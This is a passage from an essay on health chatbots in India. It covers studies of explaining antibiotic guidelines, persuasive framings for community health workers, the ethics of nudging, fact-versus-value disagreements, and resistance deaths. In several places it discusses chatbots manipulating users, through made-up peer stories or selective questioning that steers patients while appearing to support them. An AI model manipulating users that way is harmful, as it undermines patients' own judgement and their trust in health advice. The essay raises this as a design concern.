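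By these figures, participants chose the guideline treatment 134 times out of 300 (45%) in phase 1 and 226 times (75%) in phase 2. This is a large improvement, but 57 of the 100 people in phase 2 still chose the customary treatment for at least one illness. Less educated participants also remained significantly more likely to prefer the customary chatbot.

Participants used the explanations in different ways. One said an explanation let her work out whether the treatment was wrong, which she couldn't do without one. Another liked being able to cross-check the explanation. For a third, it mainly showed that the chatbot was educated.

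Others found the explanation unhelpful or suspicious. One asked why a machine would give extra information, since technology "will not say wrong things". Another rejected the advice because it meant two days away from the office, and an explanation about bacteria did not solve that problem.

### How much the Bangalore result proves

The participants were judging advice for imaginary patients. Someone who accepts a chatbot's advice for a stranger's cold might still buy antibiotics for their own, especially if it persists, and nobody tracked what the participants did when they next fell ill. They also all worked at or had ties to one urban institution, and a researcher stood beside them while they chose. Some may have guessed that they were supposed to prefer the chatbot with the careful explanation.

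One group judged the bare guideline answer against the customary answer, and another group judged the explained guideline answer against it. The groups were similar in age, sex and education, so the explanation is the most likely cause of the change, but a direct comparison of the two guideline answers would have been stronger evidence.

A more serious difficulty is that in phase 2 only the guideline chatbot gave a reason for its advice, and it also criticised the other chatbot's treatment. Participants may have favoured whichever chatbot explained itself. The customary chatbot could easily have given a reason too, such as the common belief that an antibiotic stops a cold from turning into pneumonia. Because the study didn't test this, it can't show whether explanations help people recognise good advice or simply make any advice more persuasive.

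A British experiment comes closer to answering this. Theodoropoulou, Lisi and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, asked 769 people to read descriptions of 16 imaginary visits to a doctor and say after each one whether they needed antibiotics. Twelve of the cases were bronchitis, which doesn't call for antibiotics, and four were pneumonia, which does. Some participants read only the symptoms and the findings of a chest examination. Others also read the doctor's opinion of the cause and whether antibiotics would work. A final group read all this and the result of a blood test for inflammation.

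The researchers measured how well people told the two illnesses apart with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share wanting antibiotics for pneumonia) − z(share wanting antibiotics for bronchitis)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who wanted antibiotics equally often for both illnesses would have a d′ of zero. The doctor's explanation raised d′ by 2.34, and the explanation with the blood test raised it by 2.49. The explanation alone also lowered people's general inclination to want antibiotics by 1.34 standard deviations. If half of a group wanted antibiotics for bronchitis, a fall of that size would reduce the share to about 9%.

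So people became much better at wanting antibiotics for the right illness, not just more reluctant to take them. However, the comparison group heard no medical opinion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the doctor's reasons from the effect of learning that the illness was viral. The experiment also included only doctors who were right.

Another flaw in the Bangalore study is that both of its plans for the cold include steam inhalation. Because both include it, steam can't explain why people preferred one chatbot to the other, but it is a doubtful part of a plan described as guideline-aligned. Cochrane's *Heated, humidified air for the common cold* reviewed six trials with 387 participants and found no clear benefit. One way of combining the results suggested some symptom relief, but another did not. The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2019 *Standard Treatment Workflow (STW)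 for Management of Acute Respiratory Infection in Adults* omits steam from its treatment for colds. A sinusitis guideline from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare lists steam among treatments that doctors overuse.

The trials used a purpose-built device and reported only minor side effects, but a bowl of boiling water at home is more dangerous. According to *Data on steam inhalation in combating CoVid-19*, one British hospital admitted six children with scalds from steam inhalation in the first month of the pandemic, compared with about two in a normal year. *Evaluation of Comparative Efficacy of Polyherbal Steam Inhalation Versus Polyherbal Nasal Fumigation* cites 31 admissions to Dutch burn centres over about a decade. A persuasive explanation can lead people to follow the bad parts of a plan as well as the good ones, so a developer who takes this approach has to check the plan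 first.

### Friendly voices and official ones

Chatbots can also change whom they appear to speak for. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) studied this with 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan. ASHAs are female community health workers. Nearly a million of them provide basic care in Indian villages, usually with a high-school education and limited training.

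The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same information in different ways. Asked when a baby should have the BCG vaccine, the neutral chatbot gave only the answer. Another added that 84% of ASHAs in the area give it at birth. The peer-story chatbot attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA, and the official chatbot cited Health Department guidelines. Each woman saw the four chatbots in two pairs and chose one from each pair.

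She then read four answers, half of which were wrong, and said whether she would follow them. Two answered routine questions on which the official advice is clear. The other two were about situations where the official advice was hard to carry out, such as when a family opposes a mother's wish to give birth in a clinic. In that example, the correct answer was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one was to stop.

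| Voice | Chosen, out of 61 | Followed right advice, routine | Followed wrong advice, routine | Followed right advice, difficult | Followed wrong advice, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A peer's story | 53 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health Department | 11 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

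The women liked the peer stories best and the official voice least, but they were far better at spotting errors in the official voice. Wadhwa and colleagues summarise this as calibrated trust, which means following advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong:

calibrated trust = share who follow right advice − share who follow wrong advice

For routine questions, the official voice scored 81.4 percentage points. The peer story scored −15 because the women followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The percentages imply that they followed 34 of 36 wrong answers from the peer-story chatbot and 2 of 25 from the official one. The groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

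The interviews suggest why. Many ASHAs take their questions to a colleague before a supervisor, partly because supervisors are far away and may humiliate them. One described being scolded in front of 15 others for a typing mistake. The peer-story chatbot felt like a colleague. One woman said that when it confirmed something familiar, "I didn't stop to think." Another accepted its false claim that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot told her a colleague had given the same advice, so she assumed the rules had changed. The official style made another woman slow down and compare the answer with what she knew, and she caught the mistake.

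An official voice seems unlikely to protect patients in the same way. ASHAs have learned the official rules in training, so they can notice when a supposedly official message contradicts those rules. The man with the cold has no such training and might simply obey an official voice. One Bangalore participant, who preferred the customary chatbot, asked how people like him could judge a doctor's advice at all.

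Wadhwa and colleagues varied who appeared to be speaking and did not test whether reasons help people spot errors. But they found that users in Rajasthan almost never caught mistakes made by the voice they preferred. This is a reason for caution about the Bangalore study, which measured only what people preferred.

Wadhwa and colleagues propose that a chatbot use a friendly voice while a user is exploring a subject, and an official voice with a citation when the user is about to act on a dose or a referral. They also suggest combining the voices by telling a colleague's story and then adding that the guidelines agree. They have not tested either idea. The combination might give a friendly story more authority without prompting anyone to check it.

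### Explanation and manipulation

Raghunath and colleagues call their explanations "context-aware nudges". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term nudge in 2008, used it for ways of presenting a choice that predictably change what people do without forbidding anything or changing the price much. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Critics object that many nudges bypass people's judgement, since the fruit sells better whether or not anyone thinks about nutrition.

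Raghunath and colleagues say they want their nudges to help users understand why advice differs from what they know, not to make them comply. But their main result is a rise in the number of people who would accept the guideline treatment, which a developer who wanted only compliance would also measure.

Changing someone's mind isn't manipulation in itself. If the man learns that antibiotics don't act on viruses and decides not to buy any, he has used his own judgement on a true and relevant fact. Manipulation works through something else, such as fear, flattery or loyalty to a colleague. The same sentence can work in both ways. In the Bangalore interviews, it gave some participants a claim they could check and gave at least one a reason to think the chatbot was educated.

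Thaler and Sunstein suggested that governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. A stricter test is whether the method would still work if users knew about it. A chatbot could tell the man that it mentioned antibiotics because many people in his city expect them, and the explanation would work just as well. The story about Radhika would fail this test because she didn't exist. Wadhwa and colleagues told the ASHAs afterwards that they had made up the peer and official messages, but a commercial chatbot would have no similar point at which to tell its users. Any colleague or local statistic that a chatbot quotes therefore has to be real.

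An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. The Bangalore explanation for the headache was only that injections are for acute cases, which gives no reason and might persuade a woman in severe pain that she needs one. For the toddler, the explanation was that the drug isn't recommended under the age of two, but it left out why the drug is dangerous. Only the explanation for the cold described how the drug works, but it called the guideline treatment "preferred to antibiotics", which implies that antibiotics are a reasonable second choice. A fair explanation would state that antibiotics don't help a cold and describe the signs of a bacterial infection that might need them, so that the man could check the reasoning against his own symptoms.

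But more detail can make advice harder to take in. Some participants liked the customary chatbot because it was brief, and one pointed out that it is hard to think through facts "when the body is in pain". The chatbot can give its main reason in one sentence and offer to say more.

### Guideline rule with better manners

A critic could say that this view still lets guidelines decide the treatment and only makes the advice more polite. The developer has decided what the man should take before he says anything, and his beliefs affect only the wording, so the AI isn't really listening to him. LEARN also ends in negotiation, which requires both sides to be able to change their positions.

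The critic is right that the patient can't change the recommendation about the antibiotic itself. The drug won't help him, so pretending the recommendation is open for discussion would be less respectful than telling him the truth.

But a treatment plan involves much more than choosing one drug, and evidence doesn't settle much of it. The participant who couldn't miss two days at the office had a real problem. A chatbot that took it into account would tell him that antibiotics wouldn't get him back to work sooner, then discuss what might help him through the day, whether he could work from home, and how to avoid infecting his colleagues.

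A health AI can also do more to meet a patient's wish for something to take than the guideline chatbot in the Bangalore study did. That chatbot offered paracetamol only if the man's temperature rose above 100°F. ICMR recommends paracetamol or a similar drug for aches as well as fever, and an antihistamine for a severe runny nose. The man had aching muscles, so a chatbot that followed ICMR's guidance could have offered him something to take that day. Some of the people who rejected the guideline chatbot for offering no treatment might have accepted that advice.

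The view therefore differs from simply following the guidelines only if the chatbot can change the plan, within the limits of the evidence, in response to what the user says. "Fixed" should mean that the chatbot won't recommend anything useless or harmful, though its instructions can differ from one user to another.

A deeper weakness is that deciding how to explain a treatment doesn't settle which treatment to recommend. In February 2026 an American chatbot had to choose between the Academy's vaccine schedule and the CDC's before it could explain either one. The Bangalore researchers had to decide whether to include steam in the plan. This view relies on an outside medical standard, usually international or national guidelines, and any mistakes in that standard carry over into the advice.

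It may also damage trust in local doctors. Raghunath and colleagues worry that a chatbot that presents itself as the judge of accurate care will undermine those doctors and leave patients to decide alone whom to believe. Careful wording can reduce this risk. If a doctor has already prescribed an antibiotic, the chatbot could suggest that the man ask whether she saw signs of a bacterial infection. She has examined him, so she may have information the chatbot lacks. If she has no reason for the prescription, the question gives her an easy way to change it.

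### Advice for someone who will take the antibiotic anyway

Some users will still want the antibiotic after reading a clear explanation. More than half of the participants in phase 2 chose the customary treatment at least once, so a chatbot needs a good answer for such users. It can help them without endorsing their choice, as it would help the man who asked about azithromycin and his heart medicine.

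The chatbot should say once, plainly, that it advises against the antibiotic and why. It should then ask which drug the user has, what else he takes and whether he has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic. After that, it should answer his questions without repeating the advice in every message. It should not choose an antibiotic for him to buy or work out a dose, because there is no correct dose of an antibiotic for a cold.

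Some of the practical advice depends on where he lives. Fluoroquinolone antibiotics such as levofloxacin also act against tuberculosis, so ICMR tells doctors not to use them for ordinary pneumonia treated outside hospital. In a country with as much tuberculosis as India, a man who takes one for a lingering cough may feel better for a while and discover much later that he has the disease. The chatbot should therefore warn him about these drugs in particular, and tell him to get a tuberculosis test if his cough lasts more than two weeks.

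It can also suggest that he wait. Family doctors in Britain sometimes give patients a delayed prescription, to use only if they get worse or don't improve within a set number of days. In trials, about three in ten patients with a delayed prescription took the antibiotic, compared with more than nine in ten of those given one to use immediately. A man who already has the tablets at home could leave them unopened for a few days. But no doctor has examined him, so if he becomes breathless, has chest pain or keeps a high fever, he should see one instead of starting the tablets himself.

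Some people will take practical help as approval. Doctors accept that risk when they give clean needles to people who inject heroin, because infection is worse. The argument is weaker for a cold, since the man would lose nothing by skipping the drug and would avoid all its risks. That is a reason to put the recommendation first and keep it clear, but not to withhold a warning about a drug he is about to swallow.

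The chatbot should also tell him, before he takes the first tablet, that he will probably recover within a week or two either way. In *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing*, Sievert, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked 2,448 British adults to imagine that they had an ear infection, took an antibiotic as a precaution and got better. Participants then rated what had cured them, from 0 for their immune system to 100 for the antibiotic. The average was 73 among those told nothing about natural recovery, and 61 among those whose imaginary doctor had told them beforehand that most such infections clear up without treatment and that antibiotics were ineffective in this case.

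Plain wording may matter. In an earlier experiment with 252 people, the doctor gave the same recovery rate but said only that antibiotics would probably not be necessary, and this made no difference. That experiment was much smaller, so wording may not fully explain the different results. Even with the plainer warning, most people gave the antibiotic more credit than their immune system. Those who credited it more also expected antibiotics slightly more for a later, unrelated illness, though the link was weak. The man in Bangalore will probably also credit the antibiotic when his cold clears up, but if the chatbot told him in advance that the cold would clear up anyway, he has a reason to doubt that conclusion.

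## Whether the disagreement is about facts or about values

The man with the cold and any doctor who would tell him to skip the antibiotic both want him to get well, but they disagree about what the drug does. Other patients reject guideline advice because they have different priorities, can't follow it, or think someone else should decide. An adviser who attributes all these cases to "culture" will respond badly to most of these patients.

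### Four kinds of disagreement

The table sorts some of the remarks that Raghunath and colleagues recorded in Bangalore by the kind of disagreement each one expresses.

| Kind of disagreement | Remark | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| What a treatment does | Antibiotics "never have side effects" | Give the evidence |
| Aims and priorities | A sick child needs "anything to feel better quickly" | Ask what matters most, and say which treatment serves it |
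| Practical constraints | The patient needs medicine because he can't miss two days at the office | Change the plan |
| Who should decide | "I would take an injection if the doctor says" | Help the user put the question to a doctor |

Raghunath and colleagues instead grouped the remarks by what made advice seem legitimate, such as a prescription at the end or a doctor-like manner. Their grouping helps explain why people accept advice, while the one used here shows what would have to change before they agreed with it.

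Many remarks could fit more than one row. One participant rejected the advice to rest because "Action is better than doing nothing." This person might believe that any drug speeds recovery, which is a claim about facts, or might hate waiting. A chatbot can find out by asking whether the user would still want the drug if it made no difference to the illness. Someone who says no disagrees with the guideline about facts.

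People can also have the right priorities but be mistaken about the facts. Another participant called a child's illness "an emergency situation". Urgency is appropriate when a toddler is losing water quickly, and it is a reason to give oral rehydration salts. The parent's only mistake is thinking that the antidiarrhoeal drug deals with the danger.

If someone's objection is about who should decide, facts about drugs won't resolve it. One participant found the guideline chatbot hard to take seriously because it gave the patient more options than a typical Indian doctor would. Another wanted people "to sit with us and tell us right and wrong". Patients can reasonably let someone they trust decide, but they still need that person to be right about the drug.

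*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) warns against exaggerating cultural differences in how patients make medical decisions. Many Asian health systems formally involve the family, but Western patients also consult relatives and friends. In the paper's view, the contrast between individual and collective decision-making is greater in theory than in practice.

Nobody counted how many of the Bangalore participants gave each kind of reason. Support for guideline treatment rose substantially after a one-sentence explanation, which suggests that many participants had disagreed about facts, although some may only have taken the explanation as a sign of competence.

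### A cold and a sore throat

Two common illnesses show why it matters whether a disagreement is about facts or values. For the first, the common cold, Cochrane's *Antibiotics for the common cold, an infection of the upper respiratory tract* (2013) pooled six trials with 1,147 participants. People who took antibiotics were 0.83 times as likely to have lingering symptoms as those who took a placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.14, so chance could easily explain the difference. Adults on antibiotics had 2.6 times the risk of side effects.

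That interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but the reviewers thought many participants probably had unnoticed chest or sinus infections, and antibiotics may have helped some of them. Since antibiotics don't act on viruses, the most reasonable estimate of their benefit for a true cold is zero.

Sore throats are different because bacteria cause some of them, most often group A streptococcus, or strep. Cochrane's *Antibiotics for adults and children with sore throats* (2021) covers 29 trials with 15,337 cases. Without antibiotics, 82% of patients had no symptoms after a week. For every 100 people given antibiotics, about 17 more would be free of a sore throat on day three, and about 6 more after a week. An earlier version of the review, *Antibiotics for sore throat* (2016), estimated that antibiotics shortened the pain by about one day on average.

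The reviewers couldn't estimate the side effects, because the trials reported them poorly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that antibiotics give 10 people in 100 diarrhoea or a rash. Someone who cares only about their own comfort should take them if:

people helped per 100 × value of recovering sooner > people harmed per 100 × badness of a side effect

For a sore throat, the numbers are 17 and 10, so the drug is worth taking for anyone who thinks a side effect is less than 1.7 times as bad as an early recovery is good. A teacher who has to talk all day might take it and a man with a delicate stomach might not, even if both understand the evidence perfectly.

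For a cold, the drug helps no one, so the left side is zero however much the patient values recovery. Once the man in Bangalore learns this, skipping the drug follows from his own priorities, and he doesn't have to adopt anyone else's.

A chatbot should check whether more facts would narrow the choice before it asks about priorities. An Italian consensus statement, *Treatment of acute pharyngitis in children*, reports results from an earlier version of the Cochrane review separately for patients with and without strep. Doctors had to treat 6 patients with strep for one to benefit on day three, compared with 21 patients without it. On the same assumption about side effects, a patient without strep would have to value an early recovery about twice as highly as avoiding a side effect for treatment to be worthwhile. A throat swab could therefore settle the question for many people.

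Where someone lives can also change the balance. Untreated strep occasionally leads to rheumatic fever, which can permanently damage the heart. In the trials, antibiotics cut the odds of rheumatic fever by about 64%, but most of those trials date from the 1950s, when the disease was more common. It is now rare in rich countries but still a serious problem in parts of India, so a patient there may have a better reason to take antibiotics for strep than a Danish patient with the same priorities.

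The man in the Bangalore study had no sore throat. If he had mentioned one, his cough and runny nose would still have suggested a virus, but a careful chatbot would have asked more questions before ruling out antibiotics.

When the choice does depend on priorities, a chatbot could help users work out what theirs are. Allen and colleagues propose this for consent to treatment in hospitals. A patient would first discuss her goals with a doctor, then talk to a language model at home for as long as she liked. The model would explain the options, help her apply her general values to the decision, and report her questions and any misunderstandings to the doctor. The doctor would talk to her again before she consented.

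A much shorter exchange would be enough for a sore throat. The chatbot might ask whether the user has to sing on Thursday and whether antibiotics have upset her stomach before. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could subtly manipulate patients while appearing to support them. Asking about the singing but not her stomach would be an example.

### Value judgments in guidelines

A guideline panel has to make the same trade-off for people it will never meet. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt et al., 2025) describes how panels should do this under GRADE, the system for rating evidence and making recommendations. Members start with evidence about what patients value, then choose the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important.

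Suppose antibiotics shorten a sore throat by one day. A panel will count this benefit in the drug's favour if it decides that patients care about gains of half a day or more, but not if it decides that they care only about gains of two days or more. The panel's view of what patients care about can therefore determine the recommendation.

According to *Core GRADE 7*, panels should make a strong recommendation when a treatment's good effects clearly outweigh its bad ones, and a conditional recommendation when the balance is less clear. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all informed patients would choose the treatment, while a conditional one implies that many would but a good number would not. Panels should also state the values behind their recommendations.

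A chatbot can therefore simply recommend a treatment that a guideline strongly recommends, unless something about the user makes it unsuitable. When the recommendation is conditional, the chatbot should describe the trade-off and ask what the user cares about. If it gives both kinds of recommendation with the same confidence, users may mistake the guideline panel's priorities for medical facts.

Panels may make a recommendation conditional because patients' values differ, but they also nearly always do so when the evidence is weak, even if all patients want the same thing. A chatbot should tell the user which reason applies, because thinking harder about her priorities won't help if nobody knows whether the treatment works. A recommendation against a drug can also reflect a health service's budget more than the drug's effect on the patient.

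American guidelines on sore throats recommend testing patients who are likely to have strep and treating those who have it. Dutch guidelines largely reserve antibiotics for patients who are very ill or at special risk, on the grounds that most sore throats clear up without treatment. Rheumatic fever is rare in both countries, so the difference probably comes more from how the panels weighed small benefits and risks than from local disease.

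Bui and colleagues give a less convincing example from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. American doctors combine a bone scan with FRAX, a risk calculator with about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and sex. Bui and colleagues see this difference as a sign that culture, economics and subjective preference shape guidelines, but which tool predicts fractures better is mostly a technical question. Values matter more when a panel decides how high the fracture risk must be before someone should take a drug for years.

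### Choices that rest on false beliefs

If a man buys antibiotics because he wrongly believes they cure colds, respecting his autonomy may not mean respecting that choice. Savulescu and Momeyer (1997) argue in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* that true beliefs promote autonomy. They reason that doctors inform patients so that patients will hold true beliefs about their treatment, but information can't achieve this if the patient reasons badly from it. A doctor who takes consent seriously should therefore help her patients think rationally as well as give them the facts.

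They apply this standard to beliefs, not to the choice itself. A smoker who fully understands the risk of lung cancer may be foolish to continue, but the choice is his own. A smoker who thinks filters remove the danger, however, hasn't agreed to the risk he is taking.

Savulescu and Momeyer's main example is Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them. Savulescu and Momeyer call this belief irrational because they think Witnesses ignore the historical context of the biblical passages and are inconsistent in refusing blood while accepting communion, in which Christians drink wine as the blood of Christ.

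Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, replies that Witnesses regard the wine only as a symbol, so they are not inconsistent. He objects more broadly that any test of rationality will probably impose the dominant culture's beliefs on everyone else. Doctors already accept irrational decisions from competent adults, such as a patient who dislikes medicine and tries alternative therapies before filling a prescription. Bock would keep competence as the only test.

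He also defends people who rely on authority. Everyone learns from experts and teachers, and a patient can be right to trust them without checking each claim. If autonomy required people to test all their beliefs against opposing views, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

Bock's objection to a rationality test is persuasive for religious beliefs. As he points out, perhaps only evidence from God or the afterlife could change a Jehovah's Witness's mind about blood. The objection is less persuasive when the belief is about antibiotics. A placebo-controlled trial can test that belief, and the man with the cold already accepts its measure of success, whether people get better.

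Bock's point about authority, however, applies well to the man. He trusts antibiotics because doctors have prescribed them and he has always recovered afterwards. His belief is false, but he has decent reasons for it, so a chatbot that treated him as irrational would be rude and wrong.

Some philosophers also deny that a mistake makes a choice less autonomous. Suppose a woman who means to go to Leeds misreads a timetable and boards a train to York. In their view, she has still directed herself, whereas if a clerk had lied to get her onto the train, he would have directed her. By this reasoning, the man who buys a useless antibiotic acts autonomously unless someone has deceived him. Savulescu and Momeyer could answer that the woman never chose to go to York, whoever caused the mistake.

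The dispute matters a good deal to anyone who can overrule a patient, but less for a chatbot, which can't stop the man from visiting a pharmacy. Savulescu and Momeyer hold that correcting his belief makes his choice more autonomous. The opposing view is that he is already autonomous but needs the correction to get what he wants. Neither view supports acting like the clerk and telling him that the antibiotic will work.

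### Moral relativism

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. In some places, families expect a doctor to tell them about a relative's cancer and keep it from the patient. Doctors elsewhere would consider this a serious wrong, even if they agreed about the diagnosis.

Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies hold different moral beliefs. Normative relativism is the much stronger claim that what is right in a society depends on what that society believes is right. Survey evidence that moral beliefs differ would not establish normative relativism, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer.

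Surveys can also make moral differences look larger than they are. If parents in one city give toddlers antidiarrhoeal drugs and parents in another give rehydration salts, both groups probably want their children to live but have heard different things about how to treat diarrhoea. An observer could mistake this for a difference in their ideas of good parenting.

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued against normative relativism in *Against Relativism* (1999). In her view, a custom is not justified just because it exists, and a relativist has no good way to criticise a harmful custom, such as female genital cutting, if the society accepts it. Relativism would also make reformers within that society wrong by definition until they had persuaded the majority. Macklin still thought that a universal principle, such as respect for persons, could require different conduct in different places.

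The usual defence of relativism, that it encourages tolerance, is self-defeating. If people everywhere ought to tolerate other societies' customs, at least one moral rule applies everywhere. And if morality depends on each society's beliefs, a society that believes in forcing its customs on its neighbours is right to do so.

The philosopher David Wong offers a better answer in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that more than one morality is true, but not all are. People need morality to live together, and human nature limits which systems can make that possible. Some adequate systems put more weight on individual rights, and others on family and community. Wong can therefore condemn a cruel custom while accepting two different ways of making medical decisions. Macklin could reply that this is close to her own view, since she also allows one principle to take different forms. They would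 still disagree about whether a single principle underlies all the acceptable forms.

Wong's position would allow a health AI to follow local custom on who hears a diagnosis and who takes part in the decision. But an individual patient may not share that custom. Allen and colleagues suggest letting patients state how directly they want to hear bad news and how much they want their families involved, instead of assuming their preferences.

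Antibiotics do not work on colds even if Wong's position is correct, so anyone who wants a chatbot to recommend them for colds out of respect for local values needs a different argument.

### The survey of 348 professionals

Bui and colleagues' survey shows how easily questions of fact and questions of value can be confused. They told respondents that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, then asked which of two opinions they were more inclined to support. The first was that the answer should depend only on current scientific knowledge, not on language. The second was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should refer to "the medical practices applicable within the cultural framework" of that language.

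The 348 respondents, from Germany, Spain and the United States, were 170 medical professionals, 121 people who work on language technology and 57 anthropologists. On average across the three countries, 19% of the anthropologists chose consistency, compared with 54% of the medical professionals and 61% of the language-technology group.

Within the two divided groups, only the German medical professionals, who leaned towards consistency, differed significantly from an even split. They also differed significantly from their American counterparts, who leaned towards adaptation. Bui and colleagues suggest that American medicine pays more attention to culture. In support, they found that the share of medical papers on cultural topics was highest in the United States and lowest in Germany, the same order as support for adaptation. But with only three countries, two unrelated rankings would match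 by chance one time in six.

The samples have other limits. They included at most 20 anthropologists from each country. Bui and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks and partly through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. They checked language-technology respondents by asking them to complete the title of a famous paper in the field, and asked anthropologists to name their subfield, but had no such check for medical professionals. Some medical respondents gave graduation dates several years in the future, so they were presumably students. All three countries are rich, so the samples leave out places like India, where the gap between custom and guidelines may be wider.

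Bui and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for the respondents. They told 11 models to answer as a member of one of the professions in one of the countries. Models answering as anthropologists chose consistency 16% of the time, close to the real anthropologists' rate, but they chose it 84% of the time as medical professionals and 80% as language-technology workers. They did not reproduce the difference between German and American medical professionals. A developer who consulted models instead of people would have concluded that doctors largely agree.

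The harder problem is that the two options didn't separate medical content from communication, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor might choose consistency because she doesn't want a chatbot to recommend antibiotics for colds when asked in Hindi. An anthropologist might choose adaptation because he wants the chatbot to explain colds in terms that a Hindi speaker will recognise. Their answers would count as disagreement, although a chatbot that gave the same treatment advice in every language and adapted the explanation would satisfy both.

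The written comments suggest that this happened. In 13 of the 44 relevant comments, the largest group, respondents said that medical content should stay the same while communication adapts. Eight respondents said that illness is culturally situated, seven warned that adaptation could lead to harmful bias, and three criticised the choice between two options. Only about one respondent in eight left a relevant comment, so nobody knows how many of the others held the same mixed view.

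The options also combined facts with values. Under the first, the answer should rest exclusively on scientific knowledge, but that knowledge can't settle whether an earlier recovery from a sore throat is worth the risk of diarrhoea to a singer. The second relied on local medical practices, which could mean a national guideline, a traditional remedy or a doctor's habit of prescribing antibiotics for colds. A respondent might support following the guideline but reject the doctor's habit.

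Language was also a poor stand-in for culture, a problem raised in eight of the comments. Spanish speakers in Madrid, Buenos Aires and rural Oaxaca have different health systems and beliefs about illness. A respondent could want a chatbot to consider all these differences and still think that the choice of language should make no difference.

A survey about particular cases would be more useful. The same doctor might want an AI to give the same answer everywhere about antibiotics for a cold, recommend different drugs for typhoid in Karachi and Ohio, and ask about the patient's priorities before answering a question about a sore throat. In Bui and colleagues' survey, she would have had to choose one side.

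## Harm to other people and to children

A singer deciding whether to take an antibiotic for a sore throat can weigh a faster recovery against an upset stomach because both would happen to her. But taking it also helps resistant bacteria spread, and they may infect strangers, for whom she can't consent. A parent who chooses a treatment for a toddler is also taking risks with someone else's body.

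### How one course breeds resistance

Antimicrobial resistance is the evolution of microbes that survive the drugs used against them. The man with the cold carries trillions of mostly harmless bacteria in his gut and throat and on his skin. An antibiotic can't act on his virus, but it kills many of these bacteria. A few may already resist the drug because of a chance mutation or a gene acquired from another bacterium.

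Suppose a man taking an antibiotic carries a billion bacteria of one species, and 1,000 of them are resistant. If the drug kills 99.9% of the others, about a million susceptible bacteria remain. The resistant share has risen from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and the survivors have plenty of room to multiply.

In 2007 Malhotra-Kumar and colleagues reported a trial that measured this effect in 224 healthy volunteers, who took a placebo, azithromycin or a related antibiotic. In the azithromycin group, the share of throat streptococci that resisted this class of drug rose by about 53 percentage points within days of starting treatment. It was still higher than in the placebo group six months later.

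People pass resistant bacteria to their families through hands, food and shared toilets, and to their neighbours where sewage reaches the water supply. Carriers usually feel well. Bacteria can also copy resistance genes to other bacterial species, often several genes at once, so using one drug can favour resistance to other drugs. Resistant bacteria do harm when they reach the blood or lungs of someone vulnerable, such as a newborn or a surgical patient, and the first antibiotic the doctor tries doesn't work.

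### How many people die

The best-known estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance, meaning that they would not have occurred if the same infections had responded to drugs. It also estimated 4.71 million associated deaths, which would not have occurred without the resistant infections. This larger count therefore includes many people who would have died even if drugs had worked against their infections.

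India accounts for nearly a quarter of the attributable deaths. *The burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data and reports 266,734 attributable and 987,254 associated deaths there in 2021. India's attributable death rate has fallen since 1990 from about 27 to 19 per 100,000 people, but the total has grown with the population.

The WHO still relied on the 2021 figures in November 2026, according to *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026). The forecast of 39 million deaths is global, and South Asia's share is 11.8 million deaths attributable to antimicrobial resistance (AMR) between 2025 and 2050 (University of Oxford, 2024).

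These estimates depend heavily on modelling because many countries have little data, and they may be too low for some patients. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study that followed almost 10,000 people who caught severe infections in 41 Asian hospitals. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers attributed 19.8% of deaths to resistance, whereas earlier modelling had suggested 10.5%.

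Newer surveillance counts infections instead of deaths. About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide were resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). The share was one in three in the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India (UN News, 2025). National Herald's *India amongst worst-hit by AMR* reports that 71% of bloodstream infections in India with *Acinetobacter*, a common hospital bacterium, were resistant to the last-resort drug imipenem. Laboratories in poorer countries mostly test patients who are very ill or whose first treatment has failed, so these shares probably overstate resistance in ordinary infections.

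Nobody knows how many of the deaths result from people taking antibiotics for colds. Hospitals and farms also use large amounts of antibiotics, and bad sanitation spreads resistance whatever its source. A chatbot would be exaggerating if it told the man in Bangalore that his tablets would kill someone.

### Reused needles

Injections can harm other people more directly. A trace of a patient's blood can enter the needle and syringe, and if the provider reuses them, that blood can infect the next patient with hepatitis B, hepatitis C or HIV. Changing only the needle doesn't prevent this, because blood may remain in the syringe. Many people with hepatitis C don't know they have it, so the woman with headaches could pass on an infection as well as catch one.

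WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* estimates that 0.9 million people caught hepatitis C in 2024. About 44% of them were people who inject drugs, but unsafe medical injections remain an important cause in some countries.

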